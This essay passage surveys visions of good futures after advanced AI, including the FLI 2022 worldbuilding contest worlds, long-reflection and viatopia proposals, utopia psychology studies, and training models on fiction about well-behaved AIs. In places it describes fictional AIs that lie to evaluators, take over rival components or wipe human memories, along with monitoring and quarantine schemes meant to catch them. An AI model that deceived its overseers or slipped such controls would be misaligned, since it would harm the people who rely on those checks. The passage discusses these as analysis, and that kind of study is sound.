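Karnofsky doesn't discuss children in his account of the doors, but people in his world of art and games still raise families. A child born there hasn't chosen that world. She could visit the waiting room at eighteen, but by then everyone she loved would be behind one door. Karnofsky guarantees the people in that world enough to live comfortably. Sharing resources between worlds would be harder, because anyone can add a door, and someone might design a world that needs a whole galaxy of computers.

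### Dividing the universe by distance

Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* is mainly about dividing resources between two kinds of values. Nardo has "mundane" values, such as weekend parties, the admiration of friends and raising children, and "exotic" ones, such as maximising total well-being. A party is a poor use of matter for someone who wants as much well-being as possible, but parties need very little matter. The resources near Earth could therefore go to mundane values, and distant galaxies and the far future to exotic ones. If people could reach a billion galaxies, keeping the Milky Way for ordinary life would use only about a billionth of the total.

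This division is generous to both sides, but it doesn't give anyone a right to leave. Distance would make that right hard to provide. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, so its inhabitants couldn't turn to Earth for help. The first settlers would have to bring any protections with them. New minds would need those protections most, since people who wanted to maximise well-being might create enormous numbers of them to serve a purpose they never chose.

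A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* expects the distant region to be divided among many competing long-term values. The commenter also imagines everyone living a traditional life on Earth while millions of copies of them live in space. The person on Earth probably could not consent for the copies, who would soon have lives of their own.

The compromise works when people want different things from the same resources. It fails when one group objects to something another does, such as torture, no matter how far away it happens. Nardo thinks the whole outcome is desirable but has put its chance at only about 5–10%.

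### A good position to choose from

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risks, then spend as long as it needs working out which future would be best, and only afterwards take steps it can't reverse. He calls the middle stage the long reflection.

Keeping everyone reflecting would be hard. A group that felt sure of its answer would have a reason to claim distant resources before anyone else did, so some authority would have to enforce the wait. That authority might also control which arguments people heard. Even without interference, people's values could drift over the centuries without improving.

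In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, uses "viatopia" to mean a state of society that is likely to lead to a very good future, whatever that future turns out to be. He thinks past utopias contain mistakes that are obvious to us, and that our descendants would find any utopia we designed abhorrent. But he still wants a goal, and proposes that a "sufficiently-specified" viatopia should be the "north star" for the transition to superintelligence.

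A long reflection or something like Nozick's framework could be part of a viatopia. It is difficult to recognise a good starting point without knowing the destination. One way is to look for conditions that would help people reach many destinations, such as the schools and hospitals in the reply to Popper. Another such condition is that no dictator can silence critics, because people can then still correct their other mistakes.

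*How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, turns this condition into policies. It suggests targeted export controls, treaties between countries including the US and China, and measures to protect AI models from theft. It also proposes preventing any single country from dominating after AGI, since even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed people to work or fight. These proposals are closer to a target than any of the four designs above because they rule out some futures, favour some laws over others, and allow for checks along the way, such as whether governments have signed the treaties.

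The proposals for viatopia don't settle whether AI development should speed up or slow down. One proposal is to accelerate it in democracies by removing unnecessary rules. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection that includes the same essay, also lists slowing the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself. A government would struggle to do both, and people who agree on viatopia could still disagree about which would make it more likely.

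### How much a good future could still miss

Nozick judges a community by whether its members would rather live somewhere else. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* uses a more demanding standard. They compare humanity to a ship looking for an island, which it may reach because the island is large or because the crew navigates well. They argue that the island is tiny, meaning that very few possible futures come close to the best one.

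MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion free and happy people live in many different cultures without war. They measure its value with gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better one and extinction within a few hundred years is exactly as good as getting the lesser one for certain. Most people would choose the common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of such an extinction. This means they value it more than a tenth as much as the best future, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is a mistake.

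Part of the reason is that a rich society can have a terrible flaw that most people ignore, as they believe ours does with factory farming. A future society could make similar mistakes about digital minds, the right size of population, or how much happiness makes up for suffering. If the value of the future is a product of many such factors, several moderate mistakes can ruin it. With ten factors at 0.7 each, the future has

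0.7^10 ≈ 0.028

of the achievable value, or less than 3%. To keep 90% of the value, each of the ten factors would have to reach about 0.99.

A society's value depends heavily on whether the factors multiply or add, as with the ingredients of a good life in fun theory. If the ten factors were added with equal weight, the same society would have 70% of the achievable value. Multiplying seems right for some pairs, since a trillion digital minds with no feelings add no happiness.

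The number of factors also matters, and there is no obvious way to count them. If "treatment of digital minds" scores 0.7 as one factor, splitting it into their rights and their happiness, at 0.7 each, lowers the total by another 30% even though nothing in the society has changed.

Mistakes may also be correlated. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a society reflects well and gets all ten factors completely right, and a 30% chance that it gets them all completely wrong. Each factor still averages 0.7, but the expected value of the future is 70% of the maximum rather than 3%. The calculation is a good reason not to assume that a pleasant future is close to the best, but we can't use it to estimate how much value we should expect to lose.

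MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue from how value grows with resources. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a society that leaves most galaxies unused loses most of the value it could have had. If value levels off, a small civilisation might come close to the maximum, but they argue that many views of this kind still make a mostly great future hard to reach. If goods and bads count separately, each with its own limit, then on one natural model using even one part in 10^22 of resources for something bad can keep the future from being mostly great. Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the limit avoids this problem, but then a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

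Trade offers another way to a near-best future. Suppose two groups each control half of all resources. One cares only about the 1% of resources nearest Earth, and the other values all resources equally. If they split every region in half, each gets 50% of what it wants. If the first group takes the nearest 1% and the second takes the rest, they get 100% and 99% of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that compromise of this kind might succeed even if most people have mistaken values. But someone with the right values has to take part and have something to trade, and farmed animals have nothing to trade.

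The disagreement with Nozick is about who can judge a future. The common-sense utopia would look much like his framework after it had worked well for centuries, and its inhabitants might find nothing wrong with it. That would be enough for someone who treats their judgment as final, but not for someone who thinks they could all be mistaken, perhaps about minds that have no say, and should keep looking for problems.

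A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* doubted that its questions affected what to do now. The reader argued that if well-intentioned people control an aligned AGI, they can hold something like the long reflection and get the answers then. One of the authors replied that the questions do matter, but it was still unclear how much progress people could make on them.

### Whether an ideal can guide choices now

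Rory Gillis's *What if AI development goes well?* defends "AI ideal governance", the study of what institutions and rules for AI should look like in the future. The researcher Allan Dafoe identified it as a field in 2018. Gillis answers the worry about coercion by pointing out that a plan for institutions need not tell people how to live, and that its authors can revise it. He cites the freedom-centred utopia that did best in Karnofsky's poll as an example of an ideal that respects differences.

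Gillis uses a 2021 World Economic Forum report on the future of work to show that an ideal can guide action. In one vision, machines take over the dull tasks and people keep the fulfilling jobs, while in another, machines do all the work. Someone who prefers the first has a reason to develop AI that works alongside people, and someone who prefers the second might campaign for a universal basic income. A foundation could use the difference to choose between funding software that helps nurses and funding robots that replace them. But people who lose dull jobs also need money, so a basic income might be useful in both futures. The choice of ideal therefore matters only where the two lead to different policies.

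Gillis accepts that nobody can predict how AI will develop. He recommends ideals that people could reach by several routes, and thinks planning can be useful even when the plan fails. If people found they wanted a world without work but couldn't automate everything, they could still look for ways to share leisure more equally.

A commenter thought Gillis had said too little about how strange any honest ideal would sound. As Yudkowsky did with Franklin, the commenter imagined a medieval scholar baffled by modern democracy, and worried that work on such ideals would discredit a field that already struggled for respect. That worry is a better reason to present ideals carefully than to avoid them, and it applies less to ideals for existing institutions. Gillis suggests, for example, asking what a private AI laboratory committed to safety would put in its constitution. If the answer included an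 outside board with the power to stop a release, staff at a real laboratory could check whether theirs had one.

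## What these futures assume and what they leave out

Unlike Nozick and MacAskill, who could leave daily life to the people who would live it, entrants in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest had to describe it, so their assumptions are easier to see. Besides "To Light", "Peace Through Prophecy", "Core Central" and "Hall of Mirrors", the judges gave prizes to four other worlds, all of them third prizes.

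In "Digital Nations", by a team based in Nairobi, rising seas drive most Tongans from their islands, and the United Nations recognises Tonga as a country without land. People in this world raise AIs called digital persons in nurseries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What if we had digital nations untethered to geography?*. "AI for the People" is by the writer Chi Rainer Bornfree, the Occupy Wall Street co-creator Micah White and the illustrator J. R. Harris. In it, a lottery picks lawmakers and AI lets people talk with animals, as Bornfree explains in the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals?*.

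In "Computing Counsel", everyone has a group of AI advisers. Mark L., one of its three authors, discusses it in the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI advisors helped us make better decisions?*. In "Crossing Points", by five people in Britain, AGIs cost so much to run that their users are mostly governments and companies. Two of the five, Elaine Czech and Vanessa Hanschke, appear in the Future of Life Institute's *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?*.

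The table compares all eight worlds, mainly from what their creators said in interviews. A dash means "not established"; the entry may still cover the topic in its timeline, two stories or written answers.

| World | Alignment | Who controls AI | Why there is no war | Wealth | Daily life | Who loses | Animals and digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Light | Tests that reveal an AI's plans before release | A global alliance, then humans merged with the AGI | A shared fright; constant contact in virtual reality | Equal shares of future resources | Virtual reality; esoteric arts in space | People who refuse treatment and die | Uploaded people; animals' wishes might count |
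| Peace Through Prophecy | Unsolved; strict limits and joint research | An international programme | A treaty after a near-disaster | Nobody has to work | Construction, parties, sport | — | AIs develop emotionally and creatively; animals — |
| Core Central | Intent analysis, then a watchdog body | One AI network inside every government | Governments gradually merge | Higher living standards; division — | Less and less work | Dictators, dominant countries, dissenters | The designers gave neither any weight |
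| Hall of Mirrors | Unsolved; quarantine | DeepMind | — | Endless credit for people in debt | Office politics, AI therapy | People trapped in media bubbles | Elephants tamed by gene editing; cheap, disposable AIs |
| Digital Nations | People raise AIs like children | AIs are partly independent | — | Inequality falls late, with AIs' help | Membership of several communities | Islanders who lose their land | AIs are persons; less factory farming |
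| AI for the People | AIs live partly in human bodies | Shared servers in orbit | International cooperation on AI | Income from selling personal data | Politics, crafts, art | — | Animals are legal persons; AIs' status — |
| Computing Counsel | AIs check one another | Each person, with AI advisers | — | Basic income that rival companies lobby for | Small circles of friends | Displaced workers; people hooked on AI art | People come to accept AIs as persons; animals — |
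| Crossing Points | — | Governments and companies, under a UN consortium | — | Basic income | Learning, hobbies, volunteering | Manual workers; people whom designers overlook | Little change for animals; AIs — |

### What the rules required and what the authors chose

The contest rules required peace, AGI by 2040 and a balance of power between the US, the EU and China. That balance nearly forced entrants to keep humans in charge. The "Core Central" team went as far as the rule allowed by ending their story just before a vote to merge all countries into one.

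Entrants did not have to solve alignment, and "Peace Through Prophecy" and "Hall of Mirrors" leave it unsolved. The rules also did not mention a frightening incident, a basic income or reforms that spread from country to country. Entrants had some choice over the date of AGI, which had to have existed for at least five years by 2045. One entrant's planning notes, *World Building Contest*, include this rule and put the announcement of AGI in late 2026. That leaves about 19 years of AGI to account for, while an entrant who chose 2040 had only five.

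### Alignment and the useful fright

Several authors solve alignment with a technique named for what they hope it will do. Mako Yass, who wrote "To Light", calls his "demoncatting", short for demonstrating a catastrophic trajectory. Researchers would learn how an AI stores its knowledge and then question it without it noticing, so that it had no opportunity to lie. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that this might be very difficult with large language models, which he thinks learn to lie before they learn to care about the truth.

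If such a test works only fairly well, it could create false confidence. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous AIs, and developers submit ten of them over the years. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. People would then release that AI believing it was safe.

In "Computing Counsel", developers first give AIs a "death drive", a wish to destroy themselves that takes over if anything goes wrong. Mark L. repeatedly warned listeners not to try this. In his story, an AI with this drive can mistake similar systems for parts of itself and destroy them too. Developers later build each adviser from several parts that compete for control, and the advisers also watch one another. Mark L. admitted he had no good way to stop one part from becoming slightly smarter than the rest and taking over.

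Bornfree's solution is to give AIs a stake in human bodies. Servers could probably survive far more global warming than people can, so an AI with no body might not care about the climate. An AI that experienced the world through human senses would have a reason to keep people alive. But it could still leave them little control over their lives, as farmers do with the cows they keep alive. Bornfree expected serious conflicts with AIs and hoped only that humanity would get a passing grade.

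If all these techniques fail, the limits in "Peace Through Prophecy" and the quarantine in "Hall of Mirrors" would still be worth having, because they are designed for a world without a solution. But they only provide time, which people would still have to use to find one.

Yass, Wagner and the "Core Central" team all rely on a scare to make governments take alignment seriously. It must be bad enough to change policy and mild enough to survive, and people have to notice it. The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Asked what a runaway AI might look like, the "Core Central" team told the Future of Life Institute about a fictional copyright filter that deletes unlicensed music from people's memories. Decades of songs vanish, but nobody remembers that they existed, so life goes on and the accident could not unite anyone.

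In Yass's world, the fright comes from a forecast rather than an accident, because he thinks people may get no second chance with a powerful AI that pursues its own goals. Researchers report, for instance, that a new AI predicts humans will be extinct within 50 years of its release. A forecast is much safer but also easier to dismiss.

A real emergency can make cooperation harder. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Michael Vassar, the main writer of "Hall of Mirrors", argued that governments used so much authority during COVID, and lost so much trust, that the public would not support similar measures again. If he is right, a government that waits for a warning may be unable to act on it. Officials would have to win support for chip controls and inspection powers, and put them in place, before an emergency.

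### Plenty and better institutions

All eight teams imagine a richer world, but greater wealth isn't automatically shared. In Vassar's world, energy is nearly free and travel is cheap, but most people are in debt. In "Digital Nations", inequality hardly falls until digital persons suggest new ways to reduce it. When asked how his equal shares would work, Yass said "we don't know" and that people need to find out very soon.

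Mark L. gives the most unusual explanation in "Computing Counsel", where poor people have so little left to spend that companies start lobbying for a basic income, as long as it costs their rivals more. Suppose a tax takes $1 billion from company A and $3 billion from company B and gives it to poor customers, who spend half of it with each company. If all of that spending were profit, A would gain $1 billion and would lobby for the tax, but B would lose $1 billion and could lobby just as hard against it. In practice, the companies would have to pay to make the goods, so both might lose money. Corporate greed could weaken the opposition to a basic income, but voters would probably still have to win the argument for it. Mark L. accepted that the idea fails completely if one company dominates.

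In "AI for the People", a social network lets users sell their own data, and the proceeds serve as a basic income. To pay 300 million people $1,000 a month, buyers would have to spend $3.6 trillion a year on data. Bornfree wasn't sure how the network itself would make money. The income also wouldn't be universal, since people who kept their data private wouldn't receive it.

If abundance doesn't settle distribution, politics has to, and the authors mostly expect better institutions to help. Bornfree wants lawmakers chosen by lot, like juries. Plato objected that people want a shipbuilder to build their ships, not a random citizen. Bornfree replies that political questions rarely have one best answer, that people learn politics by doing it, and that a panel can call experts. This defends the lottery well but doesn't explain who would introduce it, since elected politicians would have to vote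 to abolish their own jobs.

Reforms spread most easily when people can adopt them on their own. In "Computing Counsel", your AI adviser asks other people's advisers whether they were happy with a pair of trousers, so advertisements stop working on you without anyone having to pass a law. Competition between governments spreads reforms more slowly, and it favours those that increase growth or power. It gives governments no reason to copy a country that treats its animals well, so anyone who hopes for that kind of reform has to persuade people that it is right.

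### Which humans keep control

Tomasik (2017), who writes about reducing suffering, argued that a utopia would be unlikely even if people aligned AI and kept control of it, partly because they want incompatible things. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI should protect people from the things they all want to avoid, and leave them alone where they differ only over matters like pizza toppings. Tomasik replied that many differences are more serious. Some people would want to simulate wild nature, including animals being eaten alive by predators, which others would consider an atrocity. Some would want to make society's values permanent, which others would call tyranny.

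Tomasik thought ending scarcity would help less than people expect. Middle-class people in rich countries have enough to eat and still bully, envy and insult one another. Scarcity might also return, because some people will want to fill any amount of space with happy minds or copies of themselves. A government could forbid this, but then some people would no longer call the result a utopia.

He also asked which humans would be in control. A government might seize AGI for military reasons and impose its own way of life on everyone else. A compromise among all of humanity would be better, but he expected that those "who hold the most power" when AGI arrives would shape the outcome, regardless of the agreement's written terms. Even then, values could drift until present-day people would no longer endorse them.

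His main reason for doubt is that there has never been a utopia, so he thinks anyone who predicts one needs extraordinary arguments. People might once have expected democracy to end tyranny and the internet to make everyone wiser. Both helped, but democracies still have homelessness and the internet has echo chambers.

This record shows that the future will probably have flaws, but not that it will be bad. Someone in 1750 could have predicted that a large share of children would keep dying because that had always happened in most societies, and would have been wrong. Tomasik also sets a higher standard than the contest, whose entrants only had to describe a hopeful world that people would like to live in. Whitaker, who co-wrote "Digital Nations", said that his world "isn't a utopia" and that people in it still have problems with their egos.

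Tomasik's point about power is harder to answer. Yass's equal shares would require the richest people and countries to give up most of their advantage just when AGI had made it most valuable. "Core Central" says that dictators and historically powerful countries would lose standing, but those same rulers and countries could stop the Cores from spreading. Fear of extinction might persuade them to accept safety rules, but it gives them much less reason to give away their wealth.

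### Ideas the authors inherited

Other critics ask why a good future should include AGI at all. In 2024, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced the race to build AGI to seven connected ideologies. They called the bundle TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They think it grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which sought to breed better humans, and that it retains some of that movement's prejudices about race, class and disability. They argue that the promise of a utopia for everyone helps companies gather power and avoid responsibility for the harm their products do to marginalised people now. They also argue that researchers should build systems for definite tasks, which they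 can test, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

The history is a good reason to ask who decides which changes to a human being count as improvements, but it doesn't show that the ideas are wrong. Curing ageing would be no worse because a eugenicist had once hoped for it. The engineering argument fits the contest well, because the winners used "AGI" for a network of Cores, a child in a digital nursery and a composer in quarantine, and no single safety test would suit all three.

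The contest also supports Gebru and Torres because its rules did not allow a world that had decided against AGI. Bornfree could still object that companies develop AI mainly to make money, and imagine what artists and activists would do with it instead.

Some of the winners shared part of this criticism. A co-author of "Core Central" told the Future of Life Institute that people associate optimism with a "very monolithic" kind of Silicon Valley libertarianism, and wanted more varied hopes to compete with it. Czech, who studies technology for older people, expects designers to still treat disabled users as an afterthought in 2045. In one of her team's stories, an advanced medical AI can't understand an Indonesian grandfather's dialect. She favours designs that assume everyone depends on other people, unlike the transhumanist hope of a person without limits.

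Science fiction has passed on habits of its own. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute asked the novelists Ken Liu and Ada Palmer why people keep imagining empires. Palmer, who is also a historian, answered that empires are easy to write about because a few characters hold all the power. She said a republic with 52 overlapping offices is much harder, and gave the European Union as another difficult subject for a novel. Liu added that people who transform society like to present the change as inevitable, because then nobody can blame them for it.

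"Core Central" and "To Light" partly fit Palmer's description, since one AI network or one alliance settles the most important questions. "Core Central" does try to avoid a tidy empire. Its team admired novels full of quarrelling factions and expected separatists and religious disputes to outlast the unification. Palmer had already influenced the contest through her *Terra Ignota* novels, which Yass said had prepared him to look for the tensions in a future where everything goes well. His dove-shaped drones resemble some of hers.

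Palmer also recalled that the fourteenth-century poet Petrarch found it easier to imagine an end to war than an end to plague, yet people have since made more progress against disease than against war. Yass ends disease with a packet of medicine and the arms race with a good pair of virtual reality glasses. Judging by Petrarch's mistake, the medicine is probably more believable than the glasses.

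Liu thinks AI is taking jobs that managers had already made meaningless. Forty years ago, he says, customer service was a respected profession. Companies then reduced it to reading from a script, which made the workers easy to replace with language models. He thinks people resent a loss of dignity and participation that began long before AI. A basic income wouldn't restore either. Bornfree's lottery might, because it gives ordinary people a share in decisions. The office workers in "Hall of Mirrors", by contrast, keep their jobs but have nothing real to do.

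Trade unions rarely appear in these worlds, although workers usually bargain through them over how employers introduce machines. In "Computing Counsel", people who lose their jobs turn against the AIs, but their anger fades as they grow fond of their advisers. "Crossing Points" includes a "manual labor revolution" after robots have made physical work seem worthless. Czech also points to the uncounted work that automation creates. By her team's figures, household appliances cut housework from almost 60 hours a week in the early 1900s to 18 by 1975. But someone still has to charge, update and repair a household robot, and she expects that work to fall mostly on women and carers.

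### Refusal, and ideas from outside the West

People who refuse the change receive more attention. Some people in "To Light" turn down its medicine, although Yass thinks very few would. In "Computing Counsel", AI makes films and series so well suited to each viewer that some can't stop watching. A movement of "neo-ascetics" boycotts such entertainment. Some members later remove their sex drives, which they regard as another distraction, using a treatment that resets desires.

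Mark L.'s friends told him nobody would do this, and he answered that lonely people might prefer no desire to one that only hurts them. He was more worried that a student might change their interests to please a university. A right to refuse would not protect that student if every other applicant had accepted the treatment. The countries in "Core Central" have the same problem, since they can decline the Cores but then watch their neighbours grow richer.

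"Digital Nations" is the best example of a hopeful future that doesn't begin in California or Beijing. The team wanted to include events that Western readers tend to overlook, and Whitaker gave the example of several years of extreme drought a day's drive north of Nairobi. In the world they imagined, a country that loses its territory can keep its passports, currency and seat in international bodies, and other communities then ask for the same status. People can belong to several of these nations and leave any of them without moving. Less than a year after the institute named the winners, the Pacific country of Tuvalu announced plans to become the first digital nation.

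A digital nation can preserve a people's voice and records but can't give them anywhere to live. Another country has to admit them, and its police and courts will have more power over their daily lives than their digital government will. The entry is also only partly Kenyan, since Whitaker arrived in 2014 and another member, Dexter Findley, has since moved back to Britain.

Other winners borrowed non-Western ideas as outsiders. Bornfree adopted the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) practice of seeking broad agreement and considering seven generations. Vassar imagined a China where machines coach people in honouring their parents. These additions make the worlds more varied, but a Haudenosaunee or Chinese author might have hoped for something else.

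### Newborns, animals and digital minds

Yass promises every human an equal share of the future's resources, and his medicine would greatly extend their lives. If deaths became rare and people kept having about 130 million babies a year, the population would grow by roughly 1.3 billion every decade. Dividing the resources only once would leave those children with nothing, while dividing them again after each birth would give large families more and everyone else less. Uploading would make this problem much worse, because someone who copied themselves a thousand times could claim a thousand shares.

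Animals do best in "AI for the People". A person with an implant blinks to hear what a dog's bark means, and once people discover that other species have something to say, they start treating them as legal persons. Bornfree would let animals testify before lawmakers but not become lawmakers themselves. This could protect forests and end much cruelty by humans, but it would not settle what to do when one animal preys on another. Tomasik notes that even a peaceful commune kills insects when its members dig the garden, so by his standard no society has come close to a utopia for animals.

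In "Crossing Points", people eat mostly laboratory-grown and plant-based meat, partly because cattle diseases spread in the 2030s. Czech doubts that this changes how most of them think about animals. Even so, fewer animals would suffer, but the improvement might not last if farmed meat became cheap and safe again.

Digital minds get some kind of recognition in several of the worlds. The Future of Life Institute's summary of "Peace Through Prophecy" mentions AIs that realise their emotional and creative potential. In the Nairobi team's world, some digital persons start their own nations and invite humans to join. The "Core Central" team admitted that they had never given their AI any value in its own right, so the AI might destroy part of itself without hesitation.

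Mark L. was more open than most about what his team had left out. By 2045, people in "Computing Counsel" regret the death drive and accept AIs as persons, but they still have advisers whom developers built to serve them. He said that creating beings to be servants was "fraught with moral problems" his team hadn't explored. One is the political question of whether the advisers should vote. If each of eight billion people had ten advisers and every adviser could vote, humans would cast only about 9% of the votes. If the advisers couldn't vote, 80 billion persons would live under laws they had no part in making.

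## What the visions have been used for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran its 2022 contest partly to find ideas for its policy work, and the winning entries included many, from choosing lawmakers by lottery to a treaty on AI chips. FLI doesn't appear to have traced any of its policy proposals to an entry. Its page about hopeful futures lists six other projects, none of which is a law or a campaign for one. The entries may still have influenced staff who read them, but ideas such as chip controls had other supporters, so FLI could have adopted them without the contest.

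### The 2019 summit

The Future of Life Institute had some reason to expect more from its contest. At the launch, it wrote that several of its then-current policy initiatives had begun at an earlier worldbuilding event, the Augmented Intelligence Summit of March 2019, but it didn't name the initiatives.

The Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit* describes a four-day programme in Scotts Valley, California. Small groups made up a character and imagined a day in that person's life on "Planet 7", a version of Earth in 2045. They then designed the planet's systems, such as health care and democratic processes, and combined their work into one timeline. After that, red teams attacked the planet and blue teams defended it. The organisers called the summit an experiment to test whether a varied group could develop a realistic vision of a good AI future that would inform policy.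 However, the speakers included leading AI researchers and policy specialists, who might also have come up with good ideas at an ordinary conference.

Aguirre gave one example, the idea of AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users, which he said had led to two papers. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) sets out this idea. It doesn't mention the summit, but it is probably one of the two papers, because Aguirre and Gaia Dempsey had both organised the summit.

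In the paper, Aguirre and colleagues worried that an assistant like Siri or Alexa might seem to work for its user while steering them towards products that profit its maker. A loyal assistant would put the user first and disclose any remaining conflict of interest. The maker could charge a subscription so that its income didn't depend on the assistant's recommendations. They doubted that customers would demand loyalty strongly enough for the market to supply it, and suggested new laws or action by consumer-protection agencies.

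A legislator could vote for a proposal like this, but it is less clear that anyone had to imagine a planet to come up with it. The paper starts from the assistants of 2020, borrows the duty that doctors and lawyers already owe their clients, and builds on an earlier proposal to regulate large technology companies as "information fiduciaries". Aguirre, who was there, credited the exercise, but people aren't always good at identifying where their ideas came from. Even if he is right, his example shows only that worldbuilding helped to produce a policy idea, not that any government adopted it.

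### Scripts, courses and scenarios

The contest has mostly led to more visions. FLI had considered working with film-makers on fiction based on the winning worlds, or placing the short stories in major publications. The BlueSky Screenwriting Competition followed in October 2022, inviting new television pilots set in a positive future. The scripts had to include racial equity, climate change, progress towards peace and beneficial uses of AI. FLI's description of the competition doesn't mention the winning worlds.

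The podcast *Imagine A World* is about those worlds. FLI also lists the Foresight Institute's 2024 hackathon, its worldbuilding course and AI Pathways. Students on the course design a world for 2035 instead of 2045, which leaves much less time for lucky events in their scenarios.

In August 2025, FLI launched Tomorrow's AI, a website with 13 interactive scenarios in which advanced AI changes the world "for better or worse". Readers are meant to decide which paths people should pursue. A defender of the 2022 contest had suggested a companion contest, and the website partly serves that purpose because it also covers failures.

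The Future of Life Institute gives no audience figures for any of these projects and does not report whether anyone changed their mind, career or vote afterwards. More than 70,000 people receive its newsletter, but that is weak evidence of how many listened to a podcast or finished a scenario. The Metaculus questions attached to AI Pathways can show whether some of its milestones are reached, but not whether the scenarios helped cause them.

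### Does imagining utopia make people act?

Psychologists have tested part of the claim that hopeful visions motivate people. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of how thinking about an ideal society affects people's engagement with their own. In the first experiment, 201 Americans recruited online rated how much they wanted to do things like volunteer for a group that supports social change. Those who first wrote about their own utopia averaged 4.76 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.34 for those who didn't.

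That difference is about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 63% of the utopia writers would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the exercise had no effect. The utopia writers were also less satisfied with their society (d = −0.45) and no more inclined to escape into daydreams.

The control group had written nothing, so the act of writing might have caused the difference. In a second experiment, with 197 people, the control groups described an ordinary day or their present society. Imagining a utopia still raised people's willingness to act, but it had no detectable effect on those who described their present society before their utopia. "Backcasting", the method taught on the worldbuilding course, starts from the desired future, which is at least the more promising order.

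These are modest effects on what people said they wanted to do a few minutes after the exercise. Participants also described their own utopias, so the results apply more directly to the contest's entrants than to their readers. Someone who becomes dissatisfied with the present and wants to change society might campaign to slow AI down, or might want AGI as soon as possible.

In a later pair of experiments, reported in *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked people to imagine a utopia, either a clean, green city where everyone has just enough or a rich city where computers and robots meet almost every human need. In the first experiment, with 124 people, neither city raised the average desire for social change. But people who liked the green city more also wanted more change, and were more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the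 high-tech city had no detectable link to either. People rated life there as less warm than their own ordinary lives.

The people who liked the green city may already have been more inclined to campaign, since an experiment can't randomly assign people to like something. The second experiment, with 288 people, provides better evidence because it assigned people to groups, and those assigned to the green city were more willing to take environmental action than those in the other two groups. But that measure favours the green city. Someone inspired by the robots might have wanted to study engineering or lobby for an AI law, and the questionnaire would not have measured that.

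The second experiment also suggests a reason for the difference. Participants thought ordinary citizens could do more to bring about the green city, and this belief predicted how much they wanted to protect the environment. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people expect experts to advance technology anyway. Amodei likewise expected market forces to deliver many of AI's benefits anyway. If this is the problem, a hopeful story about AI should give its readers something to do. Wagner's does, because a reader could ask a city council to try a prediction market, but a story in which a packet of Brightmoss arrives by drone does not.

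The high-tech city is the closest anyone seems to have come to testing a vision of life after AGI, but its description mentions neither AGI nor any danger from it. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a future in which AGI goes well. Researchers could easily do so by giving people one of the prize-winning worlds, a disaster scenario or an unrelated story, then checking a month later who had written to a politician about AI. They would need a large sample, because people approach these tasks very differently. In *What could be?*, Lizzio-Wilson, Thomas and colleagues set out to find different types of utopian thinker, but instead found wide variation in how people responded to being asked for a utopia. They concluded that a utopia needs the "right ingredients" before it leads to action.

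### Stories for AIs to learn from

The newest use of hopeful fiction is as training data, because language models may imitate the AIs in the stories they learn from. Scott Alexander helped the AI Futures Project defend its gloomy scenarios against the worry that they could teach AIs to misbehave. He joked that if the worry were justified, someone could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about well-behaved AIs.

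In 2025 Alexander's grant programme gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce about five thousand AI-written novels in which AI goes well. His project is called Hyperstition, a word for a story that helps bring about what it describes.

The funding proposal, Manifund's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, roughly estimates that a training set has about a trillion words, including 700 million words of fiction about AIs that misbehave and 300 million about AIs that behave well. Since a model can write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, another 300 million words about well-behaved AIs would cost about $7,000. There would still be less fiction about well-behaved AIs than about misbehaving ones, and the new books would make up only 0.03% of the training set. The proposal also describes any alignment strategy that depends on a nice internet as "already doomed".

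Researchers have had more success when they control the training themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). About 1% of one model's training text was invented documents about AIs behaving well, more than thirty times the share Hyperstition's books would have had. The documents covered the same situations as many of the test questions, but the model also improved on questions without matching documents, choosing the misaligned answer 6% of the time, compared with 40% for a model trained without the extra documents.

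The improvement lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. After that training, on questions that had matching documents, the model chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But it scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability. Surprisingly, a model given extra documents about *misaligned* AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one after the later training, which counts against the view that gloomy stories must do harm.

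Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens in the last tenth of training. Five thousand novels would contain about that much text, so Hyperstition's plan might be large enough if a developer added the books at the right point in training. But an author who posts them online can't control whether or when a model is trained on them. The researchers used hundreds of thousands of Hyperstition's stories in some experiments, although their main results came from other documents. *Special Persona Training*, one of the project's progress reports, describes a separate test with half a billion tokens of stories about perfectly kind, angelic beings, which had "mildly positive" results.

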